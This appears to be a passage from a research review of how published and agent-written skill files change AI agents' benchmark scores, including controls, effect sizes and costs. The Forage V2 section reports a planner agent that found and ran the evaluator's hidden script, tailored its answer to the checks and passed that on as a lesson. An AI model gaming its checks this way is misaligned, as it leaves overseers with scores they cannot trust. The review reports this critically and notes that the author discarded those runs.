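| What the receiver gets | If it does as well | If it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Many solo attempts | It had the ability, and the message made success more reliable | The message did more than extra tries would |
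| A longer solo budget | The message saved time or tokens | The agent couldn't find the solution within that budget |
| Its own best prompt | It could have written equally good advice | The message held something it lacked, or it writes poor prompts |
| A neutral text of equal length | The content didn't matter | The content mattered, whether or not it was new |
| The message without its key fact | It didn't need the message to state the fact | It needed to see the fact, though it may have known it |

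Repeated solo failures can't prove that an agent lacks an ability, but they limit how high its success rate could plausibly be. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 4.6% for 64 failures. Park and colleagues report a game that no agent solved in 64 solo attempts but that teams of five solved 65% of the time. Even if each agent had a 4.6% success rate, five working independently would produce at least one success only 21% of the time. When guessing is easy, repeated attempts can also make an agent seem to have an ability it lacks, since ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

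Giving an agent one longer run is a different test from giving it more attempts, because it can build on earlier results only within a run. An agent that needs thirty trials to find the speech service's limit will never find it in ten separate runs of three trials each.

To find the receiver's own best prompt, the experimenter has it write several pieces of advice before it sees the message, tries them on practice tasks and uses the best one on the test tasks. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, likewise uses separate tasks for development and final scoring in its elicitation guidelines. The receiver should write its advice before the test, and the writing should not count against the test's budget. In *SkillsBench*, agents that first had to write their own skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills, partly because the writing took the place of work on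 the task.

Several recent studies include a neutral text, such as the office-supply guidance and the irrelevant skills in *SkillCenter*. *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a study of skills for web development, compared each skill with an irrelevant text of the same length in bytes and also tested skills with parts removed. It found that unhelpful skills did harm mainly through their length in some models and through their content in others. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* warns that neutral text can also do harm, because unrelated instructions may change what a model does. A message that beats the neutral text therefore hasn't helped unless it also beats an empty prompt.

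Removing the key fact shows whether the agent needed to see it, but a model can know a rule and still not apply it, as the "over" and "more than" example shows. The experimenter can check for this by asking the model for the fact directly in a separate session. If Mira's model can name the archive's export address when asked, Doug's advice reminded it of something it already knew. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) uses records of agents' work and labels knowledge the agent otherwise lacked separately from warnings about pitfalls. The first label requires a judgment about what the agent lacked, and asking the agent directly would make that judgment more reliable.

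An experimenter could test how well the five comparisons work by giving the same message to a password-locked model and to a model that really lacks the ability. If the comparisons don't distinguish the two models, they will also miss hidden abilities in ordinary agents.

### Splitting a 20-point gain

Suppose an agent has to calculate a shop's sales from 1,000 order files. A post advises it to check the totals, to process each file twice and compare the results, and to leave out test orders, which are marked K7. Only some of the files contain these orders. The agent uses about twice as many tokens with the post as without it, so the experimenter also tests the agent without the post but with double the token budget, enough for a second attempt. All the figures are invented.

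| Arm | Files correct |
|---|---|
| No message, normal budget | 40% |
| No message, double budget | 46% |
| The agent's own best advice, double budget | 51% |
| The post without the code, double budget | 51% |
| The full post, double budget | 60% |

The total gain is 20 points. The extra attempt accounts for 6 of them (46 − 40), and advice that the agent could have written itself accounts for another 5 (51 − 46). The remaining 9 points (60 − 51) come from the code in the post, because without the code the post helps no more than the agent's own advice.

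The agent couldn't have learned what K7 means from any general prompt. It might have worked this out from the files, for instance by noticing that every K7 order went to the shop's own address. A solo run with ten times the budget would test that. If the agent reached 60% this way, the code would have saved it a lot of work but not given it a new ability.

The split depends on which part the experimenter adds first. If the agent scores 52% with the full post and a normal budget, the message adds 12 points and the second attempt adds 8, instead of 14 and 6. The second attempt adds more when the agent knows the code, because the agent no longer repeats the same mistake. Both calculations are correct, so the experimenter should choose one in advance or report both.

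Splitting a gain into parts also takes more data than measuring the total. If 30% of the files have different outcomes in two arms, the 95% margin on the difference between them is about 3 points with 1,000 files and 9 points with 150. With only 150 files, the 5-point effect of the agent's own advice would be indistinguishable from zero, and the true effect of the code, measured at 9 points, could be close to zero.

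### Why elicited ability still matters

The shop's owner gets more correct files whether the post taught the agent something new or reminded it of something it knew, but the difference matters when the owner decides what to install. If the agent's own advice works as well as a stranger's skill file, the owner can use that advice and avoid the risk of running the file's code. Reminders will probably also lose their value sooner than new information, because a later model may check its totals without being told to but will still need to be told what K7 means.

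People who assess risk usually want to know the most a model could do in someone else's hands. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score a motivated bad actor could reach with a similar amount of effort. It warns that a technique discovered after release may show that the developer put too few safeguards in place. It also concedes that testers can always find another improvement, so testing has no clear stopping point. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and groups of agents, with resources matched to those of likely attackers. The review asks for more detail on those resources.

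Agents that post tips for each other continue this search after the release, with far more participants than a test team has. A separate METR report on elicitation (2024) recommends a safety margin for improvements that people find later. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research on how much the choice of harness changes its estimates of the length of tasks agents can complete. Popular skill files belong in such tests too, because anyone who downloads the model can also download them.

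The risk from a dangerous post depends partly on whether it supplies a new ability or elicits one the agent already had. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more data and computing power. If a post contains a missing fact, such as the password to a company's server, deleting the post protects the server from any agent that hasn't already copied the password. Deleting a post that only prompts agents to use what their models already know helps much less, because another agent can write a similar prompt.

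## What published skill files do for the agents that load them

Researchers have tested published skill files more thoroughly than any other kind of message agents share. A file stays the same between runs, and an experimenter can give it to any agent before a task. The measured gains range from very large to none, and much of the difference comes from who picked the skill and how closely it fits the task.

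### Skills that experts picked for the task

*SkillsBench* tests skills under favorable conditions, pairing 87 tasks from eight fields with suitable skills. It runs every task three times with the skills and three times without, in 18 combinations of model and harness. The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, but by different amounts. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points, while GLM 5.1 gained 25.7.

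Natural science tasks gained the most (28.8 points), while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. The benchmark paper attributes this difference to training data, which includes plenty of code and mathematics but much less about specialist routines. In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the method US government hydrologists use and gave the function calls to carry it out, they passed 68.5%. The models had probably read about that method in training, so some of this gain may come from eliciting knowledge they already had.

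Tasks with short skills gained more than tasks with long ones. Tasks whose skill text was in the shortest quarter gained 19.0 points and those in the next quarter gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest text gained 0.7. Tasks that came with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with one to three. But every task has its own skills, so this compares different tasks, and nobody shortened a long skill to see whether it would work better. Tasks that need long skills may be harder to help with.

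The 16.6 points are too high a forecast for an ordinary skill. The benchmark used only skills in the top quarter for quality, which averaged 10.1 on a 12-point scale, against 6.2 for published skills in general. Reviewers also tried proposed tasks with and without the skills and rejected those that showed no measurable difference. This is sensible for comparing agents, but it means that tasks on which skills do nothing had little chance of being included. Agents still did slightly worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks.

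### When the agent has to find its own skill

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that the benchmark's skills fit their tasks too closely. A task on river flooding came with three skills. One explained how to download water levels, another gave the address of the official flood thresholds, and the third had code for counting flood days. These skills would work for many other American rivers, so they don't strictly leak the answer, but a user would be unlikely to have exactly those three installed.

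Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran 84 of the benchmark's tasks under conditions that came progressively closer to ordinary use. They ran each task three times per condition, and each model used a different harness. The table gives the pass rates.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
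| Benchmark's skills, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When told to load the skills, Claude scored 20 points higher than it did without any. When it could choose, it loaded all of the benchmark's skills in 49% of runs, and the gain fell to 15.8 points. In another condition, the researchers added similar-looking skills from the public collection to give the agent five to choose from. Claude then loaded all of the right ones in 31% of runs and its pass rate was 43.5%, so it lost about half of the 15.8-point gain even though it didn't have to search for skills. Qwen did slightly better with the extra skills than without them (33.7% against 31.6%), probably by chance.

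Claude lost a few more points when it had to search for skills itself. The agent could write its own queries, look at the results and search again, and the five skills it chose included about 65% of the ones supplied with the benchmark. When the researchers removed the benchmark's skills from the collection, Claude scored 3 points higher than with no skills, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than with none. With 252 runs per condition, differences this small could easily be chance. It's safer to conclude that the gain disappeared than that public skills harmed the two weaker models.

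Better search may not solve this. Liu and colleagues found slightly more of the right skills when they searched the full text as well as the names and descriptions. *SkillSeek* (2026), a study of search across a whole marketplace, reports that adding the full text to its index lowered the agents' pass rate by 3.2%. These are different measures, and a search can rank the expected skill higher but still help the agent less overall.

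Letting the agent rewrite the skills it had found did help. It first attempted the task, judged its own result without seeing the verifier, and then combined the useful parts of several skills into new ones. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the benchmark's skills, but did not help when the collection lacked them (38.4% to 37.9%). On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which nobody designed with skills in mind, Claude passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it found and 65.5% after rewriting them. But the agent without skills got no practice attempt, so some of the 65.5% may come from trying the task twice.

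*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats hand-picked skills as an upper bound on what skills contribute. Its design compares agents that have no skills, hand-picked skills, or a library to choose from. Each condition includes versions with persistent memory on and off, because an agent with notes from a similar job may not need the skill. The researchers have published the design and four tasks so far, but no results.

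### Ninety-eight public skills for programmers

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 98 public software engineering skills instead of from a set of tasks. Each skill was matched with a real code repository, and a model wrote ten tasks that the skill ought to help with. Four combinations of model and harness did every task once with the skill and once without, which makes 3,920 pairs of runs. The agents passed 76.6% of the automatic checks without the skills and 76.9% with them.

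The researchers put the full skill into the agent's context at the start, so failure to load it can't explain the lack of gain. Most of the jobs were also hard enough to show a gain. In 1,398 pairs, both runs fell short of a perfect score and passed exactly the same checks. The jobs came from the skills' own claims, which should, if anything, have favored the skills.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* classes four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. If all 98 skills were useless, about five would still be classed as helpful or harmful by chance, so most of the six deserve little trust. The two largest effects are more convincing because each has the same sign in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 percentage points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, while half of those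 without it wrote their own code, which often got details wrong. The jobs called for the library, however, so part of this gain may come from knowing what the checks required. A skill on asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

This is far below the 11.6 points that software tasks gained in *SkillsBench*. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. *SkillsBench* rejected tasks on which skills made no difference, while the other benchmark wrote ten tasks for each skill and kept them whether or not the skill helped. Many of the public skills also cover popular tools that models already handle well.

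*SWE-Skills-Bench* concludes that a skill's value depends on the agent that uses it. One piece of evidence for this is weak. With Kimi K2.6 in both harnesses, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other, but up to half would do so by chance if the skills had no effect.

GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, gained 41 points from a skill for testing with Vitest, a JavaScript tool. Without the skill, it installed the project's testing tools in only four of ten jobs and handed in untested code in the other six. With the skill, it installed them every time. The other three combinations of model and harness installed the tools in nine or ten of the jobs even without the skill, and none of them gained reliably from it. The skill seems mostly to have supplied a habit that these other agents already had, so a one-line reminder to install the tools and run the tests might have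 helped as much.

### The same skills in nine agents

Cheng and colleagues reused the 87 tasks and the skills from *SkillsBench*, testing three models in each of three harnesses. They instructed the agents to consult and use the skills. The table shows pass rates with and without the skills.

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% → 54.0% | 30.7% → 47.9% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
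| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 36.4% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% | 3.4% → 17.2% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

All nine agents scored 4.6 to 19.5 points higher with skills. The harness mattered as much as the skills. GPT-5.5 did about as well in Codex without skills as in OpenCode with them.

On 32 tasks (36.78%), the same skills helped some agents and hurt others, which these averages don't show. Some of those mixed results are probably due to chance, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs per task is a small number. The results are more convincing where an agent went from passing every run to failing every run and the logs show why.

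They then tested how well agents did with skills from a marketplace. After filtering, their collection held 37,596 skills. For each of the 23 tasks that came with a single skill, a model picked the five most relevant skills from the collection, and three of the nine agents tried the task with each of those skills.

| Agent | No skill | Most relevant marketplace skill | First choice after reranking | Benchmark's skill |
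|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen in OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 gained less than half as much from the most relevant marketplace skill as from the benchmark's own. DeepSeek gained nearly three quarters as much, and Qwen did worse with the marketplace skill than with no skill. These results are more encouraging than the near-zero gains in the study of skills in the wild, perhaps because each agent here was given one skill and told to use it.

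In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and agent (23.19%), at least one of the four lower-ranked skills beat the most relevant one. Pass rates differed among the five skills in only 27 combinations, so the top-ranked skill lost in 59% of the cases where there was any difference. If the five skills were equally good, with three runs each and a 50% chance of success per run, it would lose to at least one of the other four about 63% of the time. The order within the top five therefore seems to have given the agent little information about which skill would work best.

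The reranking tries to do better by asking what a skill lets the agent do, instead of what it is about. A model splits the task into basic operations, such as removing incomplete rows or converting a unit, and checks how well each skill supports each one:

score = (F + 0.5 × P − C) / N

Here N is the number of operations, F counts those the skill fully supports, P those it partly supports, and C those where its procedure breaks one of the task's requirements. One task asked for a clean table of laboratory results. The most relevant skill converted medical units, but it needed each value's unit as input, and the task was largely to work out those units. The second skill had rules for spotting values outside the plausible range and for dropping incomplete records, so it moved up to first.

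Choosing by this score raised the pass rate by 4.35 percentage points for two of the agents and by 5.80 for the third. Each agent had 69 runs per rank, so these gains amount to three or four extra successes per agent. Cheng and colleagues devised the method after seeing results on the same tasks, and they say it needs testing on new ones. The method is still attractive because an agent can compare a skill with the steps of its task before running anything, which takes little compute.

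Their last experiment kept the skills fixed and added a written plan for combining them, on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. The most detailed plan listed which intermediate files each step should produce and which later steps needed them. It raised pass rates by 6.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and by 11.4 for DeepSeek. In a task on reading receipts, GPT-5.5 failed all nine runs with no plan or a simpler one, and passed all three with the detailed plan. That plan included an instruction to save the text read from each receipt, and in at least one run GPT-5.5 went back to that text to correct its figures. But people wrote the plans for each task, so the gain includes the effect of their work on the problem. Testing the plans without the skills would show how much of the gain came from that work.

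### Why a sound skill can fail

The simplest reason a skill file fails to help is that the agent never opens it. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill that the agent had to open for itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. With nine unrelated skills added, agents rarely picked a wrong one and more often used none.

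Agents pushed to load skills more readily may also load ones they don't need. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure, the models that used skills best tended to be the worst at ignoring them.

How often agents load skills only partly explains how much they benefit from them. Kimi K2.5 passed no more tasks when told to load the skills than when it decided for itself. Loading rates also don't explain the differences between harnesses in *SkillsBench*. Claude Opus 4.7 opened skills less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands (68% of runs against 74%) but gained more from them (18.2 points against 11.1).

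Agents that open a skill often follow only part of it. In *Skill-Use*, no model carried out more than 64% of the required steps on average, even in the runs where it had read them. The harness also mattered, with GPT-5.5 following 62% of the steps in Claude Code and 49% in Codex. Runs that followed the skill poorly completed less of the task than runs of the same model with no skill. The researchers think this is because the agent commits to an unfamiliar format or set of tools and then doesn't follow it to the end. They may well be right, but a run that goes wrong early for some other reason will also follow fewer steps, so the comparison doesn't prove that partly following a skill lowers completion.

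Weak models have particular trouble using skills. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, tested seven models on 607 tasks and found that skills gave each model a small average gain. They then looked closely at 103 tasks on which skills helped the stronger models more. The strongest model gained 29 points on these and the weakest about 1, but the size of that gap means little because the researchers chose the tasks for that difference. The logs are better evidence, showing that in 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the agent broke a requirement stated in the skill. Some agents tried to call a file format as if it were a tool. Others worked on the skill's example instead of the user's task, or never checked the result.

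A clearer layout helps a little. *SkillJuror* moved the details of each skill into supporting files that agents could open when needed. Agents then used 3.85 separate parts of the skill per run instead of 1.18, but passed only 17 more runs out of 410.

A skill can also be right in general and wrong for the project at hand. One of the public skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench* holds templates for GitHub workflows, the scripts that test and publish code automatically. Its template for reusable workflows belongs in the folder for a project's own workflows. The job was to add four reusable workflows to a collection of templates for other people, in a folder named in the instructions. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them in the right folder and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it copied the template's location as well as its contents and failed 14. The same thing happened on two other jobs.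 Among the 118 pairs of runs in which a skill made the agent lose at least half of the checks, the verifier reported missing or misplaced files in a third of the runs with the skill and in none of the runs without it.

Finally, an agent may be unable to carry out a good procedure. One *SkillsBench* task is to arrange blocks of exams in a timetable. Its skills recommend integer programming, which can find the best possible solution but must be set up carefully. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, at least once with a simple search that keeps improving a rough timetable, but ran out of time in all three runs with them. The logs that Cheng and colleagues examined show that in one run with the skills, it set up the problem wrongly, fixed the mistake, and then spent the rest of its time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills in the same harness.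 In one of those runs its solver also failed, but it switched to a simpler method, kept a timetable that worked, and checked the files before submitting them.

*SkillsBench* found the same pattern in other tasks that went worse with skills, and suggests that every skill should state when it applies, what resources it will use and what simpler method to fall back on. Cheng and colleagues include similar advice among 17 recommendations for skill authors, such as saying when to stop retrying and which changes mean that earlier checks must be repeated. They based the recommendations on comparing successful and failed runs, and haven't yet tested whether adding them to a skill improves it.

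## What agents gain from skills written by other agents

People chose most of the skills in those tests, often after checking that they helped. *SkillsBench* also tested skills written by agents in a separate experiment. In a first session, an agent looks at a task and its files. It has Anthropic's guide to writing skills, but none of the benchmark's own skills. It is told to write one or more skills for that type of task without solving the task. A fresh session of the same model then attempts the task with the new skills, without seeing the first session's reasoning.

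The agents did worse than with no skill. The pass rate fell by 8.1 percentage points (to 34.9%) for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by 11.3 (to 35.5%) for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and by 11.5 (to 24.5%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. The benchmark's own skills raised these agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. The paper's first version, from February 2026, reported a drop of 1.3 points, but the two results aren't directly comparable because that experiment used older models and a single session in which the agent wrote down relevant knowledge and then solved the task.

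### Advice from an author that hasn't done the task

The researchers read the logs of selected runs, most of them with extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never listed, opened or mentioned the new skills. Skills that the agent never opened can't have misled it, so if these runs are typical, something else caused most of the drop in those two harnesses. Part of the drop could come from the comparison itself, because the no-skill scores come from the benchmark's main experiment. Also, 8 of Gemini's 261 runs with agent-written skills are missing, which could account for up to 3 points if they count as failures.

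In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, so writing the skill could use up the time meant for the task. In one task, which agents without skills pass, the agent had to convert a 3D model. The first session made a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

Some of the skills that agents did use presented errors as fact. One task was to calculate a mass from a 3D scan. The agent-written skill included a warning that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters, and its script applied a thousandfold conversion. The second session ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was correct. The benchmark's own skill contains a warning against assuming millimeters. Ten days after these runs,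 however, the maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the mistake may have been less clear-cut than it looked.

The clearest success was due to leakage. The first session worked in the same environment that the verifier would later grade, and the skill it wrote for repairing an unstable web page listed the exact components at fault and every identifier the verifier checks. Agents passed every run with this skill and none with the benchmark's general skill.

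The agents writing the skills were told not to solve the task, and the one that converted the 3D model anyway never finished its skill. An agent that hasn't done the task can pass on only what its model already knows and what it notices in the files, and the second session had the same model and files. An agent that reports how it built a podcast, or what happened when it tried to download a paper, has more to pass on.

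*SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) also finds that skills a model writes from its own knowledge bring no measurable gain on these tasks. The model then diagnoses each skill, for example by checking whether agents follow its instructions, and revises it without seeing any test results. This closes 47–67% of the gap between the model's skills and human-written ones. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), the best method of generating skills, which lets the model use its own feedback, raised average accuracy from 10% to 31%, while human-written skills raised it to 75%. Stronger models didn't reliably write better skills.

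### Notes from a stronger model

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) tested notes from an agent that had done the work. The task was to collect the specifications of every NVIDIA desktop graphics card from 1990 to 2024. Nobody had a complete list, so the system uses two agents. An evaluator works out how many products there are and writes a script that measures progress, and a planner writes scripts that collect the data. Neither can see the other's code. After each run, both write down lessons, and an index of these lessons becomes part of the instructions for later runs.

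Claude Opus 4.6 did the task six times and built up 54 notes. Xie gave the notes unchanged to a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for six runs, and ran Sonnet another six times without them.

| Average per run | Sonnet without notes | Sonnet with notes | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 93.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Cost | $9.40 | $5.13 | $5.05 |
| Rounds of work | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Observations about data sources seem to account for much of the gain. The notes recorded that one large database blocks automated access, and that the format of Wikipedia's tables varies between generations of cards. Without the notes, Sonnet spent several rounds repairing errors from those tables. With them, it started from a list of products it had derived from the notes and searched only for what was missing, so some of the gain may come from copied answers. Xie doesn't claim that the notes would help with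 a different task.

Coverage is also hard to compare, as Xie acknowledges, because each run's coverage is a share of its own product count. The evaluators counted between 320 and 411 products without the notes and between 266 and 359 with them. Full coverage takes 54 fewer records when the count is 266 than when it is 320. Xie plausibly attributes the higher counts to duplicates that Sonnet failed to remove. Even so, the fall in cost is easier to interpret than the rise in coverage.

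The last three runs with notes all arrived at exactly 266 products, which Xie considers the strongest evidence, but these runs weren't independent. In the final one, the evaluator defended its count by citing earlier runs in its notes that had reached the same number. No Opus run had ended at 266, so the number apparently came from Sonnet's own earlier runs, and some of the improvement may have too.

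The six Opus runs cost about $30 in total. Using the notes saves $4.27 per Sonnet run, so the savings cover that cost after about seven Sonnet runs, or sooner if someone wanted the Opus results anyway.

Notes made much less difference on two research-level mathematics questions. On one, Sonnet met all of the evaluator's criteria in every run, with or without notes. On the harder one, five of six runs produced any output with notes, compared with four of six without, but average coverage in those runs fell from 97.5% to 89.9%. There were too few runs to conclude much from either change. Xie worked alone on a small budget, and no runs received irrelevant notes as a control.

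During development, a planner found the evaluator's hidden script, ran it, and tailored its answer to the checks. It then recorded what the script checks for as a lesson, which later runs received as ordinary advice. To anyone who saw only the scores, a note like this would look like excellent advice. Xie discarded those runs and moved the planner and evaluator into separate folders.

### Experience tested on other models

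Testing on new tasks rules out copied answers. For *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) split 400 spreadsheet problems in half. A model attempted the first 200 and then studied its own runs. When a run failed, it compared the output with the correct answer, looked for the cause and tested a fix, discarding any failure it couldn't explain. When a run succeeded, it noted what worked. It then merged the lessons into one skill, favoring those that recurred. Two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 each wrote a skill this way, and each attempted the other 200 problems using either its own skill or the other model's.

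| Skill | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Draft from general knowledge | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| From the larger model's runs | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| From the smaller model's runs | 34.5% | 24.5% |

Both models did best with the larger model's skill. The smaller model gained 16.7 points from that skill and 5.5 from its own. The draft written from general knowledge made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain came from studying the runs.

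The paper's most striking result is a gain of 57.65 points on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables that was not used to write the skill. The smaller model wrote this skill from its failures alone, and it raised the larger model's score from 23.7% with the draft to 81.4%. But the same skill raised the larger model's score on the held-out spreadsheet problems by only 1 point. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill also brought the larger model to 74.7% on the table questions. The larger model could probably already answer most of these questions and failed for some simple reason that both skills corrected.

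Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, separated having the experience from writing it up. Each of six models attempted a set of tasks, five models each wrote a skill from its records, and the model that had attempted the tasks then used each skill on new ones. Across five kinds of task, there were 150 combinations. The skill helped in 75% of them and hurt in 25%, with an average gain of about 2.3 points. Some of the small losses are probably due to chance.

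The models that scored highest on the tasks didn't always write the most helpful skills. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on spreadsheets without skills (37%), but its skills helped the six models least, by 1.7 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 25%, yet its skills added 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points when Flash-Lite wrote up its runs and 4.3 when it wrote them up itself.

A skill usually helps a model that had no part in producing it, though less than a skill made for that model. *SkillRevise* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's skills to four other models on 57 tasks where GPT-5.5 had succeeded, a selection that favors its skills. Together, the four models succeeded in 52 of 228 attempts without skills, 90 with GPT-5.5's skills and 138 with skills revised for each model. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash exchanged skills. The exchanged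 skills helped in 11 of 12 cases and raised scores by 4.2 points on average, but each model did better on average with its own. In *SkillOpt* (2026), skills developed on GPT-5.4 raised the scores of two smaller versions of the model by 3.0 to 9.4 points in four tests.

Some studies report transfer in a way that doesn't show how much the skills helped. *SkillAdam* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini reaches 81% of GPT-5.5's performance when it uses GPT-5.5's skills, but that figure includes what the smaller model could do without them.

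The evidence conflicts on whether weak models should learn from strong ones. *SkillMentor* (2026) tested every pairing of eight models and found that weaker models did worse with a stronger model's skills than with their own, though still better than with none. It suggests that strong models make fewer mistakes and so leave out guidance that weak ones need. Stronger models did nearly as well with weaker models' skills as with their own. Similarly, *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes weak agents that fail because a skill omits steps that a strong agent fills in unprompted. Yet the smaller Qwen model did far better with the larger one's skill. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) also found in *WikiSkill* that a small Qwen model completed 70.2% of simulated household tasks with a larger model's skill and 63.4% with its own.

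Gaps in the reader's knowledge may matter more than the relative strength of the two models. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) compared 15 pairs of author and reader, and concluded that a note helps when it contains something the reader doesn't know, "whoever wrote it". Skills that draw on several models may be more likely to contain something new to the reader. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on the runs of several models reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's runs.

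Some of the largest gains are in robot control. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded at 12% of simulated tasks on the first try by itself and at 42% to 66% with skills from other agents, depending on which agent wrote them. On a real robot, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 4 successes in 30 trials to 21 with skills from GPT-6 Astra, though all six tasks were easy. Strong models can benefit too. *AgentAssemble* (2026) refined a skill for assembling 3D objects using only GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 43.3% with the unrefined skill and 71.7% with the refined one.

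Finished code may transfer most easily. In *SkillCraft* (2026), where skills are small programs built from existing tools, four models exchanged skills on eight hard tasks. All four succeeded every time with the skills Claude had written. But the models apparently reused those skills on the same tasks the skills came from, so the result shows that other models can run Claude's programs but doesn't show that they can apply them to new problems.

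### Ten agents and 25 options

These gains don't account for the tokens the skill-writing agent used in its practice runs. Jha and colleagues included such tokens when they compared groups of agents that could copy each other with groups that couldn't. They measured the advantage at equal token use, counting every agent's tokens.

The first experiment replaces skills with simple choices. Ten agents each pick one of 25 options in each of 100 rounds. Every option has a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs vary, so an agent has to try an option several times to judge it. In social groups, an agent may first look at what one peer chose and earned in the previous round. Each agent has 4,096 tokens per round for deciding both whom to watch and what to choose, and earns nothing if it runs out before choosing.

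To check that watching peers can pay off in this setting, the researchers used a simple algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its standard form, it gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. In round 50, an option with an average reward of 1.5 over 20 tries scores 2.1, and one with an average reward of 0.9 over two tries scores 2.9. The algorithm picks the second because having so few tries raises its score. The social version uses the same kind of rule to decide whether to watch a peer and which peer to watch. It earned 25.7 more per agent over the 100 rounds than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner.

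Three language models did not benefit in the same way. The table compares social groups with solo groups of the same model.

| Model | Total reward | Reward per token | Reward per round at matched cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −29.6% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −41.8% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −51.9% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences at matched cost is significant, and the only significant loss per token is GPT-OSS's.

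When GPT-OSS agents copied an option, it was better than the best one they had found themselves in 93.2% of the cases where a comparison was possible. But once agents could see a good option, they converged on it and stopped trying others, so the group explored much less. Some also spent too long deciding whom to watch. Qwen's social agents made a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for its solo agents.

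The researchers tried to fix both problems. They reserved half the tokens for the choice itself, and Qwen's social agents then made a choice in more of the rounds, an increase of 19.5 percentage points. They also blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and required agents to choose an untried option instead, which made GPT-OSS's social groups explore more. But neither change gave social groups a reliable advantage over solo groups, partly because solo groups got the same help. Forced exploration raised Ministral's reward per round by 1.03 in solo groups and by only 0.33 in social ones.

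### Why copying can help each copier but not the group

A simplified example shows how every act of copying can be a good decision and still leave the group no better off. Suppose that each search turns up an option worth anything from 0 to 100 points, with all values equally likely. After n searches, the best option found is worth on average

100 × n / (n + 1)

Ten agents that have each searched once hold options worth 50 points on average, but the best option is worth about 91. If everyone copies it, the average agent gains about 41 points. An agent working alone would need ten searches to find one that good.

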